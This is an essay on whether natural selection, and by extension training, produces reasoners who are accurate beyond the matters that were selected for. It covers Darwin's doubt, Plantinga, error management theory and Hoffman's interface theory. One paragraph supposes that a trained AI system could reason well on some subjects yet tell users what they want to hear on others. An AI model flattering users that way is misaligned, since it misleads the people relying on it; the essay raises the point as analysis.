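# Does selection for successful behaviour produce reasoners who are accurate in general, and should learned systems be trusted on that ground?

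## What is the by-product argument, and what doubt does it answer?

The by-product argument is a reply to an old doubt about the human mind. If natural selection shaped our reasoning for survival and reproduction, why trust it on questions unrelated to either? The argument holds that selection favours accurate beliefs where action depends on them, and that the habits of reasoning that produce those beliefs still work where nothing depends on the answer. Accuracy about distant stars or the remote past would then be a side effect of accuracy about food, predators and neighbours. The argument also bears on machine learning, because engineers adjust artificial systems to do well at particular tasks and users then ask them quite different questions.

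### Darwin's doubt

The best-known statement of the doubt is in Charles Darwin's letter *To William Graham 3 July 1881*. Graham had sent Darwin *The Creed of Science*, in which Graham argued that the existence of natural laws implies purpose. Darwin rejected that argument but admitted to an "inward conviction" that the universe is not the result of chance. But he added that "the horrid doubt always arises" whether such convictions deserve any trust, given that the human mind developed from the minds of lower animals, and he asked whether anyone would trust the convictions of a monkey.

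Philosophers disagree about how much Darwin meant to put in question. In *Evolution versus Naturalism*, Alvin Plantinga uses "Darwin's Doubt" to mean the idea that unguided evolution would probably not produce reliable minds, and he builds on it an argument against naturalism, the view that there is no God or anything like God. Wollen (2021), in *Darwin's "horrid" doubt, in context*, examined Darwin's letters and autobiography and found a narrower doubt, about abstruse metaphysical and theological beliefs and beliefs that rest on bare intuition instead of evidence. In 1860 Darwin had told the botanist Asa Gray that questions about God and design were too deep for the human intellect, and that a dog "might as well speculate on the mind of Newton". The strongest evidence is a letter of August 1881 to the civil servant Thomas Farrer, in which Darwin explained his distrust of intuition by the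 descent of the human mind from animal minds and added that he could not doubt this descent. If he had doubted every belief, he would have had to doubt the descent too, and would have lost his reason for doubting.

Wollen's reading is better supported, and Plantinga concedes in a note that Darwin probably had religious and philosophical convictions in mind. So the doubt applies to exactly those beliefs that were never tested by an ancestor's survival. Graham, the first recipient of the doubt, was not persuaded. In *From William Graham*, a reply written before 5 August 1881, he granted that one could raise all sorts of arguments against human intuitions, but wrote of this one, "I utterly fail to perceive the force of such an argument."

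Darwin's doubt, if it has any force, is a debunking argument, which holds that a belief is unjustified because what caused it has no connection with its truth. Wollen illustrates this kind of argument with a clock. Someone reads half past twelve from the dial, and a trustworthy friend then tells him that the clock stopped three months ago. It may still be half past twelve, but he no longer has a reason to think so. In the same way, Darwin's doubt removes the support that his conviction that the universe is not the result of chance seemed to have, without showing that the conviction is false. Restoring that support requires a connection between the causes of such beliefs and their truth, which the by-product argument tries to find.

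### Being right and being reliable

In his 1877 essay *The Fixation of Belief*, the American philosopher Charles Peirce treated a belief as a habit that determines how its holder will act when the occasion arises. Someone who believes that a river is shallow, for example, will wade across if she ever needs to reach the other bank. The occasion may never come, so this account allows for beliefs that never affect what anybody does.

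Beliefs also come in degrees, called credences, which are expressed as probabilities between 0 and 1. Calibration is how closely credences match how often the beliefs are true. About 70% of the claims that a well-calibrated person believes with 70% credence are true. A person can be well calibrated while knowing little. In a town where it rains on three days out of ten, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated over the year, even if she can't tell which days are more likely to be wet.

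A way of forming beliefs is reliable if most of the beliefs it produces are true. Guessing is unreliable even when a guess happens to be right. Peirce similarly judged an inference by the habit behind it, and called the habit good if it generally leads from true premises to true conclusions, whether or not a particular conclusion is true.

A long record of right answers can mislead. Plantinga gives the example of a thermometer stuck at 72 °F in a place like San Diego, where he supposes the temperature is 72 °F nearly all the time. Nearly every reading is correct, but the thermometer is not reliable, because it would also show 72 °F in a snowstorm. Testing it over a wider range of conditions can reveal the fault, since most of its readings would be false in a northern winter. Papineau insists in *The Evolution of Knowledge* that the reliability of human thought also depends on the range of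 conditions, since a method that does badly in one range of environments may do well in another. A claim of reliability is therefore incomplete unless it states the range.

The other way to show the fault is to ask what the thermometer would have read if the day had been colder. A reasoner is truth-tracking if its beliefs would have changed to match different facts. The stuck thermometer fails this test even on a day in San Diego when its reading is correct. Plantinga includes both considerations in the word "reliable", but it helps to separate them because an evolved mind could resemble the thermometer. If selection had only built in the right answers to the questions our ancestors faced, people would be right about those questions and bad at answering others.

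### Selection for a trait and selection of what comes with it

Philosophers of biology distinguish selection *for* a trait from selection *of* whatever comes along with it. For example, a heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. Animals whose hearts pumped better left more descendants, so there was selection for pumping. The noise spread too, because a heart built this way cannot pump silently. Since the noise itself gave no animal an advantage, there was selection of thumping hearts but not for thumping.

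A by-product is a trait that spread because it came with another trait that selection favoured, rather than for its own effects. In 1979, Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin called such traits "spandrels", after the tapering spaces that a builder unavoidably creates by setting a dome on rounded arches. Papineau applies the word to the human talent for forming accurate beliefs on a wide range of topics, which he thinks arose as a by-product of other mental abilities.

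How far we can rely on a by-product depends on how closely it is tied to the trait that selection favoured. If the heart's thumping had attracted predators, and if mutation could have produced a quieter heart, selection could have removed the noise and kept the pumping. Accuracy about useless matters might be as inseparable from useful accuracy as the thump is from the pumping, or evolution might be able to drop it, or even replace it with error, without harming useful accuracy.

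### The argument in four steps

The argument appears almost in full in Ray Scott Percival (2012), in *The Myth of the Closed Mind*, a book in defence of the thesis that no mind is wholly closed to argument. Percival supposes that a feeling for logic first paid its way in practical matters: avoiding predators, making tools, planning a hunt. An ancestor who could take a snarling sabretooth to be both dangerous and not dangerous would not have lasted long. But nothing, he argues, confined the new ability to the problems that had produced it. A person who learns to count coloured beads can also count apples, and can count stars. Put in order, the argument runs:

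1. Selection favours accuracy where action depends on belief.
2. That accuracy comes from general habits of reasoning, and not from answers that selection fixed one question at a time.
3. The same habits operate where nothing hangs on the answer.
4. So reasoners shaped by selection are mostly accurate there too, and drop the false beliefs they meet there.

Plantinga attacks the first step, on the ground that false beliefs can produce useful behaviour as well as true ones.

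The second step is a claim about how minds work, and it could be false even if people were right about everything that mattered to them. A newborn's dislike of bitter tastes keeps it from swallowing many poisons without any reasoning. A mind made up entirely of such responses would have nothing to apply to a new question. By contrast, in an example of Peirce's, someone sees a spinning copper disk come quickly to rest between the poles of a magnet and infers that every copper disk will do the same. The inference comes from a habit, which Peirce expresses as the principle that what is true of one piece of copper is true of another. That habit applies to any question about copper, whether or not the answer is useful. It has limits, though, since Peirce adds that the same principle is much less safe with brass.

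Peirce himself would not have accepted the third step. Four years before Darwin wrote to Graham, Peirce allowed that good reasoning in practical matters is the most useful quality an animal can have, and that natural selection might have produced it. On other subjects, he thought an animal was probably better off with a mind full of "pleasing and encouraging visions", true or not, so selection might encourage fallacy there. He offered this as a conjecture. If he was right, people do not carry their habits of reasoning from practical matters to other subjects, where they believe what comforts them instead, and the by-product argument fails for the subjects that worried Darwin.

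The fourth step contains two claims. The first is that most of the beliefs people form on idle questions are true, and the second is that people give up the false ones when they come upon evidence against them or notice a contradiction. Percival quotes an objection, mainly to the second claim, from G. A. Wells, who wrote about the survival of religious ideas. A man who believes that ether puts out fires will soon learn otherwise, but a man with a mistaken idea of the nature of the universe, or of the distant past, may keep it all his life without "the smallest surprise or disappointment". Percival grants that remote falsehoods are more likely to survive than everyday ones. He answers that people can find errors by reasoning even where experience never exposes them, because they dislike inconsistency and can work out that one belief conflicts with another. That is a fair answer, but it helps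 only where the remote falsehood conflicts with something else the person believes, and a story about the origin of the world can be consistent yet entirely false.

How much the argument establishes also depends on how one reads "mostly accurate". On a weak reading, it means only that selected reasoners do better than chance on idle questions. If a question has ten possible answers, a person who is right three times in ten does three times as well as chance but is still usually wrong. Percival's own conclusion about truth in public debate is similarly modest. He compares a true position to the favoured number on a loaded die, which comes up more often than the others but not every time.

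On a limited reading, the conclusion holds for some subjects and not for others. It might hold for astronomy and geology, where the habits people use on nearby objects still apply, and fail for theology. Plantinga suggests where the boundary could lie. Even if survival did require mostly true beliefs about matters connected with survival, he remarks, the result would not extend to philosophy or to highly abstract science and mathematics, since only "the occasional assistant professor of logic" needs to prove Gödel's theorems to survive and reproduce. Steps 2 and 3 are meant to extend accuracy beyond that boundary, and they may partly succeed.

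On a strong reading, the conclusion holds for all subjects, including whether the universe has a purpose. Fully answering Darwin's doubt would require this reading. The limited reading could leave him roughly where he was, confident of his biology but suspicious of his inward conviction that the universe is not the result of chance.

### Beliefs on which nothing hangs

A belief is action-irrelevant if its truth or falsity makes no difference to how well its holder's actions succeed. Peirce describes a man who is certain that he will go straight to heaven when he dies, provided that he performs a few simple observances. If death is annihilation, the man has had what Peirce calls "a cheap pleasure" and will not be disappointed. The belief may have changed his whole life, but it is still action-irrelevant because its falsity did him no harm.

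Beliefs can be action-irrelevant in three ways, and the by-product argument has different work to do in each.

Some beliefs are idle so far but may become useful. A herder believes there is a spring two valleys away, where she never takes her animals. Whether she is right makes no difference for twenty years, until a drought comes. Over many lives and many droughts, people whose idle beliefs are accurate will do better, so selection can occasionally act on these beliefs directly, and their accuracy is only partly a by-product.

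Other beliefs are idle for the person who holds them, although somebody could check them. Papineau imagines a man who spends a month counting the blades of grass in his garden. The result is of no interest to anyone, yet we would still say he knows how many blades there are. A neighbour could check his answer by counting again. Such beliefs matter most for testing the argument, because the holder has nothing at stake but an investigator can still compare them with the facts.

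The remaining beliefs cannot be checked. Plantinga imagines a space traveller who finds a radio-like device on a distant planet. It emits English sentences on matters the traveller knows nothing about, including whether Caesar had eggs on toast on the morning he crossed the Rubicon and whether the first human being to cross the Bering Strait was left-handed. No surviving record settles either question, and it is hard to see what could. The traveller does not know who built the device or what it is for, and Plantinga concludes that he should not believe it. If the device had also made a thousand statements that he could check, and all had proved true, he would have a stronger case for believing it. But he would still need some reason to think that whatever made it right about those statements also applied to its statements about Caesar's breakfast. Steps 2 and 3 are meant to provide that reason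 for human minds.

### The same steps for a trained system

None of the four steps depends on genes. Engineers produce a learning system by repeatedly adjusting it to raise or lower some quantity, called the training objective. For a system that learns from text, this may be a measure of how well it predicts the next word. The argument then becomes: (1) training favours accuracy where the objective depends on it; (2) that accuracy comes from general procedures inside the system, not from stored answers to the training questions; (3) the same procedures operate on questions the objective never scored; (4) so the system is mostly accurate on those questions too, and corrects the false conclusions it reaches or is given there. The weak, limited and strong readings carry over unchanged. Peirce's worry also applies, since an objective that rewards accurate answers on some subjects and agreeable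 ones on others could produce a system that reasons well about the first and tells users what they want to hear about the second.

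## Does natural selection favour true beliefs where action depends on them?

*Natural Selection Does Care about Truth* (Boudry and Vlerick 2014) begins with the example of a hominid who believes that tigers are dangerous and acts on the belief. This hominid will usually outlive one who mistakes tigers for pets. The example illustrates the case for step 1 of the by-product argument. Beliefs guide action, and true beliefs guide it better than false ones, so organisms that tend to form false beliefs leave fewer descendants. Plantinga thinks this reasoning fails even for tigers, because false beliefs could have produced the same successful behaviour. The philosopher Stephen Stich and several psychologists raise a more modest objection. Some mistakes do far more harm than others, so selection might favour a mind that makes many minor mistakes over one that is right more often.

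### Plantinga's argument against naturalism

Plantinga does not dispute evolution. His target is the combination of evolution with naturalism, and his argument has four premises:

1. If naturalism and evolution are both true, the probability that human cognitive faculties are reliable is low, or else nobody can estimate it.
2. Anyone who accepts both and sees this has a reason to stop believing that her own faculties are reliable.
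3. That reason extends to every belief her faculties produce, including her belief in naturalism and evolution.
4. No argument can remove the reason, because she would have to trust her faculties in order to follow the argument.

He concludes that nobody who understands the argument can rationally accept both naturalism and evolution. To support premise 2, he describes a thermometer from a factory whose owner hates technology and deliberately makes some of his instruments unreliable. A buyer who learns this can't say how likely her thermometer is to work, and she would be unwise to rely on it without another source of information. For premise 4, he quotes the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid, who thought it ridiculous to settle a doubt about a man's honesty by asking him.

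Premise 1 is the one that conflicts with step 1. To defend it, Plantinga imagines creatures much like us, on a planet much like Earth, and asks how their beliefs might relate to their behaviour. Their beliefs might not cause behaviour at all, or might cause it only through the beliefs' physical properties, as a soprano's high note might break a glass whatever the words meant. In either case selection could not favour true beliefs over false ones. What the creatures believe might also affect their behaviour and harm them, but Plantinga sets this aside as very unlikely. That leaves the commonsense view, on which the content of a belief (what it is about) helps to cause behaviour, and having beliefs is useful.

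Plantinga's tiger example is meant to show that natural selection does not guarantee true beliefs even if, as common sense holds, action depends on belief. Paul, a prehistoric hominid, sees a hungry tiger and runs away. He may run because he believes the tiger will eat him and he wants to live. But he would also run if he wanted to be eaten, thought this tiger unlikely to eat him, and went to look for a better one. He would run if he took the tiger for a large, friendly cat and believed that running away was the best way to pet it. Or he might think the tiger's appearance was the starting signal for a 1,600-metre race. Because actions come from beliefs and desires together, a false belief can lead to the right movement if it is combined with a suitable desire or a second false belief.

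Plantinga recognises that this covers only one action, and that it is harder to see how most of Paul's beliefs could be false and still useful. He therefore suggests errors that affect all of Paul's thinking. If Paul believes every plant and animal around him is a witch, and thinks of each one only as "that witch", all his beliefs about them are false in some respect, but he can still run from the striped witch and eat the one with berries.

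Plantinga then assigns rough numbers, although he calls the idea of a calculation "laughable". He gives a 70% probability to the view that the content of beliefs has no influence on behaviour, and a 20% chance that the creatures are reliable if that view is correct. He gives the commonsense view the other 30% and, as a concession to his opponents, a 90% chance of reliability if it is correct. The overall probability is then 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.41. He observes in a note that a reader who thought the two views equally likely would get about 0.55. That is above one half, so the conclusion that the probability is low depends on giving naturalists a strong reason to think that content has no influence on behaviour. If they reject that view, Plantinga can still say that nobody can estimate the probabilities, but this is a weaker claim.

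### A hundred beliefs

Another of Plantinga's calculations gives a far lower probability that a creature's faculties are reliable. He reasons that if a belief is a structure in the brain, its physical properties both cause behaviour and determine the belief's content. Selection preserves the structure because the behaviour is useful. He thinks the behaviour would be just as useful if the belief were false, so he gives each belief an even chance of being true. He counts a creature's faculties as reliable only if at least three-quarters of its beliefs are true.

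For 100 independent beliefs, this is equivalent to getting at least 75 heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin. The expected number of heads is 50 and the standard deviation is 5, so 75 is five standard deviations above the average. Adding the probabilities of every result from 75 to 100 heads gives about 0.00000028, or roughly one in 3.5 million. Plantinga gives the probability as no more than one in a million, and for 1,000 beliefs as below 10⁻⁵⁸.

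The arithmetic is right, but a different chance of truth for each belief changes the answer completely:

| Chance that each belief is true | Chance that at least 75 of 100 are true |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.00003% |
| 60% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 16% |
| 80% | 91% |
| 90% | more than 99.99% |

If selection makes each belief 80% likely to be true, a creature with 100 beliefs will probably pass Plantinga's test, and at 90% it almost certainly will. Plantinga's calculation gives each belief an even chance of being true. This already assumes that selection does not favour true beliefs, so the calculation cannot show it.

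The result also depends on the beliefs being independent. Suppose the 100 beliefs come from ten faculties, each with an even chance of getting all ten of its beliefs right or all ten wrong. This is closer to how minds work, since a person forms thousands of beliefs with the same eyes and memory. The creature now passes if at least eight faculties are right, which has a probability of 56/1,024, or about 5%. If all 100 beliefs are true or false together, the probability rises to one half.

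Dependence between a creature's beliefs could raise the probability that they are reliable to two-thirds. Plantinga (2007), in *Against “Sensible” Naturalism*, a reply to the philosopher Paul Draper, wrongly puts the maximum at one half. A creature with 100 beliefs might have a two-thirds chance of getting exactly 75 right, with any 75 equally likely, and a one-third chance of getting none right. Each belief would still have an even chance of being true. But two-thirds is not much of a guarantee, so rejecting independence does not answer Plantinga. An answer has to give a reason to reject the even chance.

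### What a belief makes its holder do

The philosopher Stephen Law argues, in a paper included in Secular Frontier's blog post *Plantinga’s Evolutionary Argument Against Naturalism refuted*, that a brain structure that causes a certain behaviour could not just as easily have been a belief about anything. If it could, the even chance would be reasonable. He imagines a man desperate for water. A structure in the man's brain, together with this desire, makes him walk five miles south. The structure is quite likely to be the belief that there is water five miles south, and very unlikely to be the belief that there is water to the north or that Paris is the capital of Bolivia. If the only water he can reach is to the south, he lives, and his belief was true. Someone whose brain sent him north would probably have had a false belief, and would have died.

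Law suggests that behaviour helps determine what a belief is about, but that other properties can count too. He compares this to a points system in which a brain state needs 30 points to count as a particular belief. Producing the right behaviour in one situation might earn it 20 points, and doing so in another might earn it 20 more. Some property unconnected with behaviour might earn 15, while behaviour typical of a different belief might lose 12. No single property is essential, but a state that produces the right behaviour is more likely to qualify. Selection would then favour true beliefs even if content caused nothing, because it would favour the brain states that count as true beliefs. Law offers this as a suggestion that many people find intuitive, and says that Plantinga would have to refute it.

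Boudry and Vlerick agree with Law and compare Plantinga's view of content to a view about the labels on a calculator. If someone swaps the labels on the 3 and 4 keys, the calculator works as before, but this doesn't show that the keys could have meant anything, because the key now marked 4 still enters a 3. Boudry and Vlerick also say that Plantinga fails to distinguish the effect of a belief's truth on behaviour from its effect on whether that behaviour is beneficial. A hominid who believes that a mushroom is harmless will eat it whether or not he is right, but whether eating it does him any good depends on whether he is right.

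In his reply to Draper, Plantinga offers a different defence, that survival doesn't require beliefs. A frog can catch a fly without believing anything about flies, because structures in its nervous system track the fly and control the frog's tongue. Plantinga calls such structures indicators, and notes that the human body also has them for blood pressure and temperature. He then imagines a creature in a bathtub with an alligator. The creature believes that the alligator is a mermaid, or that it is itself sitting under a tree eating mangoes. It will still leap out of the tub if its indicators send the right signals to its muscles.

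Boudry and Vlerick answer that evolution depends on the path a lineage has already taken. Most organisms manage without wings, but most birds need them because their ancestors took to flying. Likewise, bacteria manage without beliefs, but an animal that uses beliefs to direct its actions needs them to be roughly true. This is a good answer for such animals, but the creature in the bathtub seems to have beliefs that don't affect its behaviour, which its indicators control instead. For that case, Boudry and Vlerick rely on the philosopher Evan Fales, who argued that a brain capable of belief uses too much energy to have evolved without affecting behaviour. Plantinga supposes that the mango belief might cause the leap after all. But then Law's question applies again, because it would be strange to call a brain state that makes its owner jump away from alligators a belief about mangoes.

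Law's thirsty man has an ordinary desire, whereas Plantinga's stories about Paul change the desire along with the belief. We can test these stories by imagining Paul in other situations. If he thinks he is in a 1,600-metre race, he will stop after 1,600 metres even if the tiger is still behind him. If he wants a tiger to eat him, he will stand still when he meets one that looks likely to eat him. We can repair each story by adding another false belief, but we have to do this again for every new situation, while a man who wants to live and knows that tigers are dangerous needs no such additions.

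It is also unclear whether evolution could have produced the repaired versions. In *Plantinga's Probability Arguments against Evolutionary Naturalism* (1998), Brandon Fitelson and Elliott Sober object that selection can only act on variants that actually existed. Zebras have no machine guns because no ancestral zebra had one, not because running away from lions works better than shooting them. Similarly, Plantinga can imagine minds that combine false beliefs with compensating desires, but he gives no reason to think that any of our ancestors had such a mind.

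Fitelson and Sober also reject the inference to self-defeat. Even if naturalism and evolution undermined the claim that the great majority of our beliefs are true, they might not undermine the weaker claim that a fair number are true, and a person could consistently count her belief in evolution among them. Plantinga acknowledges that they helped him find an error in an earlier "preliminary" argument, in which he had confused the probability of reliability before any evidence with its probability given what we already know, but he maintains that the main argument is unaffected. Marques Segundo (2023), in *Darwin's doubt or Plantinga's conviction*, argues that Plantinga's case for a low probability begs the question and does not match the way evolutionary scientists usually reason.

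None of these objections defeats the example of Paul's belief in witches, because he runs from the right animal at the right time in every situation. But he is right about where the tiger is and what it will do to him, and his only mistake, thinking it is a witch, makes no difference to what he does. Plantinga can call most of Paul's beliefs false because he counts a belief as false if any part of it is. Step 1 claims accuracy only where action depends on belief, and there Paul is accurate. The example is a stronger objection to step 4, since a mind could apparently be right about where every tiger is and what it will do, yet wrong about the nature of everything it sees.

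### When one mistake costs more than another

Stich imagines an animal that eats many kinds of food, some of which may be poisonous. If it mistakes good food for poison, it loses a meal, but if it mistakes poison for good food, it may die. An animal that is too quick to suspect poison could therefore do better than one that makes fewer mistakes. McKay and Dennett (2009), in *The evolution of misbelief*, discuss this alongside an older example of Dennett's, in which a beast has to decide which rivals it can beat in a fight. The beast is safer if it gives way to a few it could have beaten, and this also saves it the effort of telling close cases apart.

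In *Rationality, Reliability, and Natural Selection* (1988), Richard Feldman rejected some of Stich's other arguments but agreed that selection need not favour mainly reliable ways of forming beliefs. The psychologists Martie Haselton, David Buss and Daniel Nettle have developed the idea into error management theory. According to this theory, if one of two errors regularly reduced fitness more than the other over evolutionary history, selection should have produced a bias towards the less harmful error. They use it to explain why people judge an approaching sound to be nearer than a receding one at the same distance, and why men tend to overestimate women's sexual interest. Their claim is narrower than Donald Hoffman's claim that perceptions tuned to fitness generally outcompete perceptions tuned to truth.

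For example, an animal that hears a rustle must decide whether to flee. It loses 1 unit of fitness if it flees when there is no predator, and 99 if it stays when there is one. If the probability of a predator is *p*, the expected loss is 1 − *p* from fleeing and 99*p* from staying. Fleeing has the lower expected loss when 99*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, so the unequal losses make fleeing the better choice whenever *p* is greater than 1%.

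Suppose that 2% of rustles come from predators. Over 1,000 rustles, an animal that always stays meets 20 predators and loses 1,980 units. One that always flees runs from nothing 980 times and loses 980 units. Always fleeing is the better policy even though it is the wrong response 98% of the time.

Two animals can both flee every time while holding different beliefs. One correctly believes that the probability of a predator is 2%, and flees whenever it exceeds 1%. The other believes that the probability is 60%, and flees whenever it exceeds 50%. They behave identically and lose the same amount, so selection on these flights does not favour the false belief over the true one, and an observer could not tell from the flights alone which animal was mistaken. McKay and Dennett make the same point about people who look both ways before crossing a road that is almost certainly empty. These people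 correctly believe that a car might be coming, not that one is.

The accurate animal has an advantage when conditions change. In a famine, an animal might lose 11 units instead of 1 by leaving a feeding place, which raises the threshold to 11/(11 + 99), or 10%. An animal that knows the probability is 2% and adjusts its threshold will now stay, and will lose 1,980 units over 1,000 rustles. The animal that believes 60% will still flee unless its threshold rises a great deal, and will lose 10,780. Overestimating danger also harms an animal whose threshold is right. If only 0.2% of rustles come from predators and the ordinary losses apply, the animal should stay, but it will flee needlessly if it mistakes 0.2% for 2%.

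So the unequal consequences of different errors explain cautious behaviour without any false belief. But natural selection could still favour a biased belief in some conditions. If an animal uses a belief for only one decision, and the consequences of each error never change, it gains nothing by keeping an accurate probability and a separate threshold for acting. It might need less brain tissue if it took every rustle for a predator. That advantage disappears when the animal uses the same belief for several decisions. The probability that there is a lion in the reeds matters for whether to run now, whether to drink there tomorrow and where to leave the young. An exaggerated estimate that leads to the right decision about running may lead to wrong decisions about the rest.

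Evolutionary history also matters, because evolution modifies existing traits. The political scientist Dominic Johnson argues that belief in gods who punish wrongdoing might have restrained selfishness using fewer resources than an accurate sense of the risk of being caught, or that early humans might already have been disposed to believe in unseen agents, so only a small change was needed. McKay and Dennett think the question of which design uses fewer resources will remain unsettled until researchers can compare the actual mechanisms and the resources each requires.

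Haselton and Buss accept that selection could have produced cautious or bold behaviour without false beliefs, but they reply that this is no evidence that it did. Dogs cool themselves by panting, but this doesn't show that people have no sweat glands. They also suggest that a false belief could have effects that a policy of action would not. If a man wrongly believes that a woman is interested in him, his confidence may make her interested. McKay and Dennett find this the most promising of Haselton and Buss's suggestions, and it reveals a gap in the example of the two animals, where a belief could affect fitness only by affecting when the animal fled. If a belief also changes its holder's mood or health, or the way others respond, an accurate belief with a well-chosen threshold may not be an adequate substitute for a false one.

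### False beliefs that help

McKay and Dennett looked for false beliefs of this sort. They first divide false beliefs according to whether the mind that produced them was working properly. Similarly, a watch that loses ten minutes a day may be defective, while a cheap one that loses one minute a day is performing as advertised. A patient with dementia who takes his own reflection for a stranger has a false belief because his mind is not working properly. A healthy person who believes a skilful liar also has a false belief, but nothing is wrong with her.

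Most false beliefs in healthy people are side effects of limited information, time and brainpower. McKay and Dennett argue that a false belief must meet three conditions to count as an adaptation. First, it must have helped its holders regularly, since luck can reward any belief. Stich describes a man who correctly believes that his flight leaves at 7:45, catches it and dies in a crash, but such accidents are too rare for selection to act on. Second, it must be a real belief and not just cautious behaviour. Third, the belief itself must help, rather than be an unwanted product of a helpful system. A smoke detector that gives false alarms is better than one that misses fires, but the false alarms are still a nuisance, and a detector that made neither mistake would be even better.

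Several well-known candidates fail these conditions. The biologist Robert Trivers proposed that people deceive themselves in order to deceive others more convincingly, but McKay and Dennett know of no direct evidence for this, and a preliminary study of McKay's found that strong self-deceivers were, if anything, less trusted. Religious belief might restrain selfishness, but experiments that reminded people of God had not clearly shown that belief was responsible for the effect. Sham medicines help some patients recover, but on the account McKay and Dennett favour, the body evolved to hold back its immune defences, which use up resources, until there are signs of safety, and a sham medicine merely triggers this system by mistake.

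The only remaining candidates are positive illusions, which are unrealistically favourable views of oneself, one's future and the people one loves. In one study, 95% of people rated their partners above average for qualities such as intelligence and warmth. In another, most parents thought their own children had more good qualities and fewer bad ones than the average child, and these parents were more satisfied with parenthood. McKay and Dennett suggest that these beliefs help couples stay together and care for their children.

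They also cite evidence that unrealistic optimism is good for health. One study in the late 1980s followed gay men who had been diagnosed with AIDS about a year earlier. Two-thirds of them died before the study ended. Those who scored high on realistic acceptance of death typically died nine months earlier than those who scored low, even after the researchers allowed for age, time since diagnosis, number of symptoms and how healthy the men considered themselves. Optimism may reduce the body's stress response, which is harmful when prolonged. But the study does not establish that optimism caused the longer survival, and living longer with a fatal disease does not necessarily mean having more descendants.

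The main objection is that positive illusions do harm as well as good. The psychologist David Dunning describes people with high blood pressure who ignore their doctors because they overrate their ability to treat themselves, and smokers who underrate their risk of disease. He doubts that anyone would want an overconfident pilot in bad weather. The psychologist Carol Dweck adds that ancestors who overestimated their skill against predators or their stores of food for the winter might not have survived. She also cites evidence that positive illusions are weaker or absent in East Asian societies, which would be surprising if they were a general human adaptation. McKay and Dennett reply that culture may have evolved along with genes, and that the cross-cultural evidence conflicts. But they concede that more research is needed on whether the illusions appear in the situations where they would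 have been useful.

The philosopher Owen Flanagan questions whether many positive illusions are beliefs at all. A boxer who announces that he will win may be expressing hope or trying to unsettle his opponent, and he can truly believe that he *can* win even if he loses. McKay and Dennett answer that if both boxers believe they *will* win, at least one of them has a false belief. They are right, but it is hard to tell from a questionnaire whether people believe they will succeed or only hope to, or believe they can, so Flanagan's objection weakens much of the evidence for positive illusions.

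Even if McKay and Dennett are right about positive illusions, this is less damaging to step 1 than it seems. They emphasise that the falsity of these beliefs is not what makes them useful. A mother's high opinion of her child helps her care for it whether or not the child is exceptional. Since the truth of her belief makes no difference to its usefulness, the belief is action-irrelevant in the same way as the belief in heaven that Peirce described. Where truth does matter to success, as with Dweck's hunter facing a predator, selection should keep the illusion within limits. McKay and Dennett conclude that for survival "the exchange rate with truth is likely to be fair in most circumstances". Boudry and Vlerick endorse that conclusion, although like John Wilkins and Paul Griffiths they allow that selection may favour truth on some subjects and not on others.

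### Why believers make mistakes

People can be wrong even about things they handle every day. *False beliefs and naive beliefs* (Casati and Bertamini, 2010), a commentary on McKay and Dennett's article, discusses common and persistent mistakes about the physical world. People misjudge how a pendulum swings, how objects fall and what they would be able to see in a mirror. In one experiment, waitresses did worse than housewives at judging how water lies in a tilted glass, perhaps because their work had taught them to attend to the glass. People don't need a correct theory of liquids to carry a drink across a room, and Casati and Bertamini think that some of these false beliefs are useful in the situations where people normally rely on them.

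In *Hypotheses That Attribute False Beliefs* (2021), William Roche and Elliott Sober give a more general reason to expect error. They show that organisms that take risks in forming beliefs can be fitter than organisms that take none. Suppose an animal comes across 100 fruits. It gains 1 unit for each fruit it correctly believes to be ripe and loses 2 for each mistaken belief. A very careful animal waits for conclusive evidence, forms only ten beliefs, gets them all right and gains 10 units. A bolder one judges every fruit by its colour and gets 90 right and 10 wrong, so it gains 90 units and loses 20, for a total of 70, seven times the careful animal's total.

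If each mistake meant losing 20 units instead of 2, the bold animal would lose 110 units overall and the careful one would do better. How much error survives selection therefore depends on how harmful the errors are. Selection should produce careful judgement where mistakes do serious harm and hasty judgement where they do little, as long as the mind can treat the two cases differently. Mistakes about the distant stars did our ancestors almost no harm. If people still judge such matters carefully, it must be because the habits they use where mistakes are harmful carry over to questions where they are not.

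## When does success at many tasks require an accurate picture of the world?

A false belief is more likely to cause failure when it has to guide many decisions. Several researchers have tried to make this idea precise, mostly by studying perception, where it is fairly easy to specify what an animal can and can't tell apart. Their results show how much accuracy selection favours in beliefs that guide action, and what that accuracy concerns.

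### Perception as an interface

The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman denies that natural selection gave us accurate perceptions. According to his interface theory of perception, the things we see are like icons on a computer desktop. Two files in the same folder on the screen may be far apart on the disk, and the desktop is useful partly because it hides this. Hoffman thinks even space and time may belong to our interface and not to the world behind it.

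*Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* (Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues, 2022) explains the theory with a frog that lays its eggs in brackish pools. The eggs die if the water is too fresh or too salty, and do best somewhere in between. Suppose the frog sees salinity as one of four colours. The colours could follow salinity, from the freshest pools to the saltiest, or they could follow the payoff, from the pools that suit the eggs best to those that suit them worst. A frog with payoff colours sees very fresh and very salty water as the same, but it is better at choosing a pool because all four of its colours mark differences that affect its eggs.

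Hoffman and his colleagues simulated evolution in which perceptual systems that tracked payoff competed with systems that tracked the real quantity. Those that tracked payoff regularly took over the population, and the others died out.

### What the Fitness Beats Truth theorem proves

Hoffman's group also has a mathematical argument. *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (Prakash, Stephens and colleagues, 2021) compares two strategies for choosing between things that an animal senses. Both strategies start from the same sensations and the same probabilities for their possible causes. An animal using the "Truth" strategy picks the most probable cause of each sensation and acts as if that cause were certain. An animal using the "Fitness-only" strategy averages the payoff over all the possible causes, weighted by probability, and chooses the sensation with the highest average.

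In their example, an animal must choose between two items that give it different sensations, A and B. Each item could be any of three foods:

| Food | Payoff | Probability given A | Probability given B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 1/13 | 1/5 |
| 2 | 4 | 9/13 | 1/5 |
| 3 | 3 | 3/13 | 3/5 |

The Truth animal takes A to be food 2 and B to be food 3. It prefers food 2, so it chooses A, which gives it 5 units on average. The Fitness-only animal works out that B is worth 6.6 units on average, because of the one-in-five chance of the excellent food, so it chooses B.

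The Fitness-only animal wins here, but its beliefs are no less accurate than its rival's. It uses all the correct probabilities, whereas the Truth animal considers only the most probable cause. Anyone who knew the true odds and wanted to eat well would do what the Fitness-only animal does. So the example shows that treating a probable guess as a certainty is harmful, but it gives no reason to think that accurate credences are.

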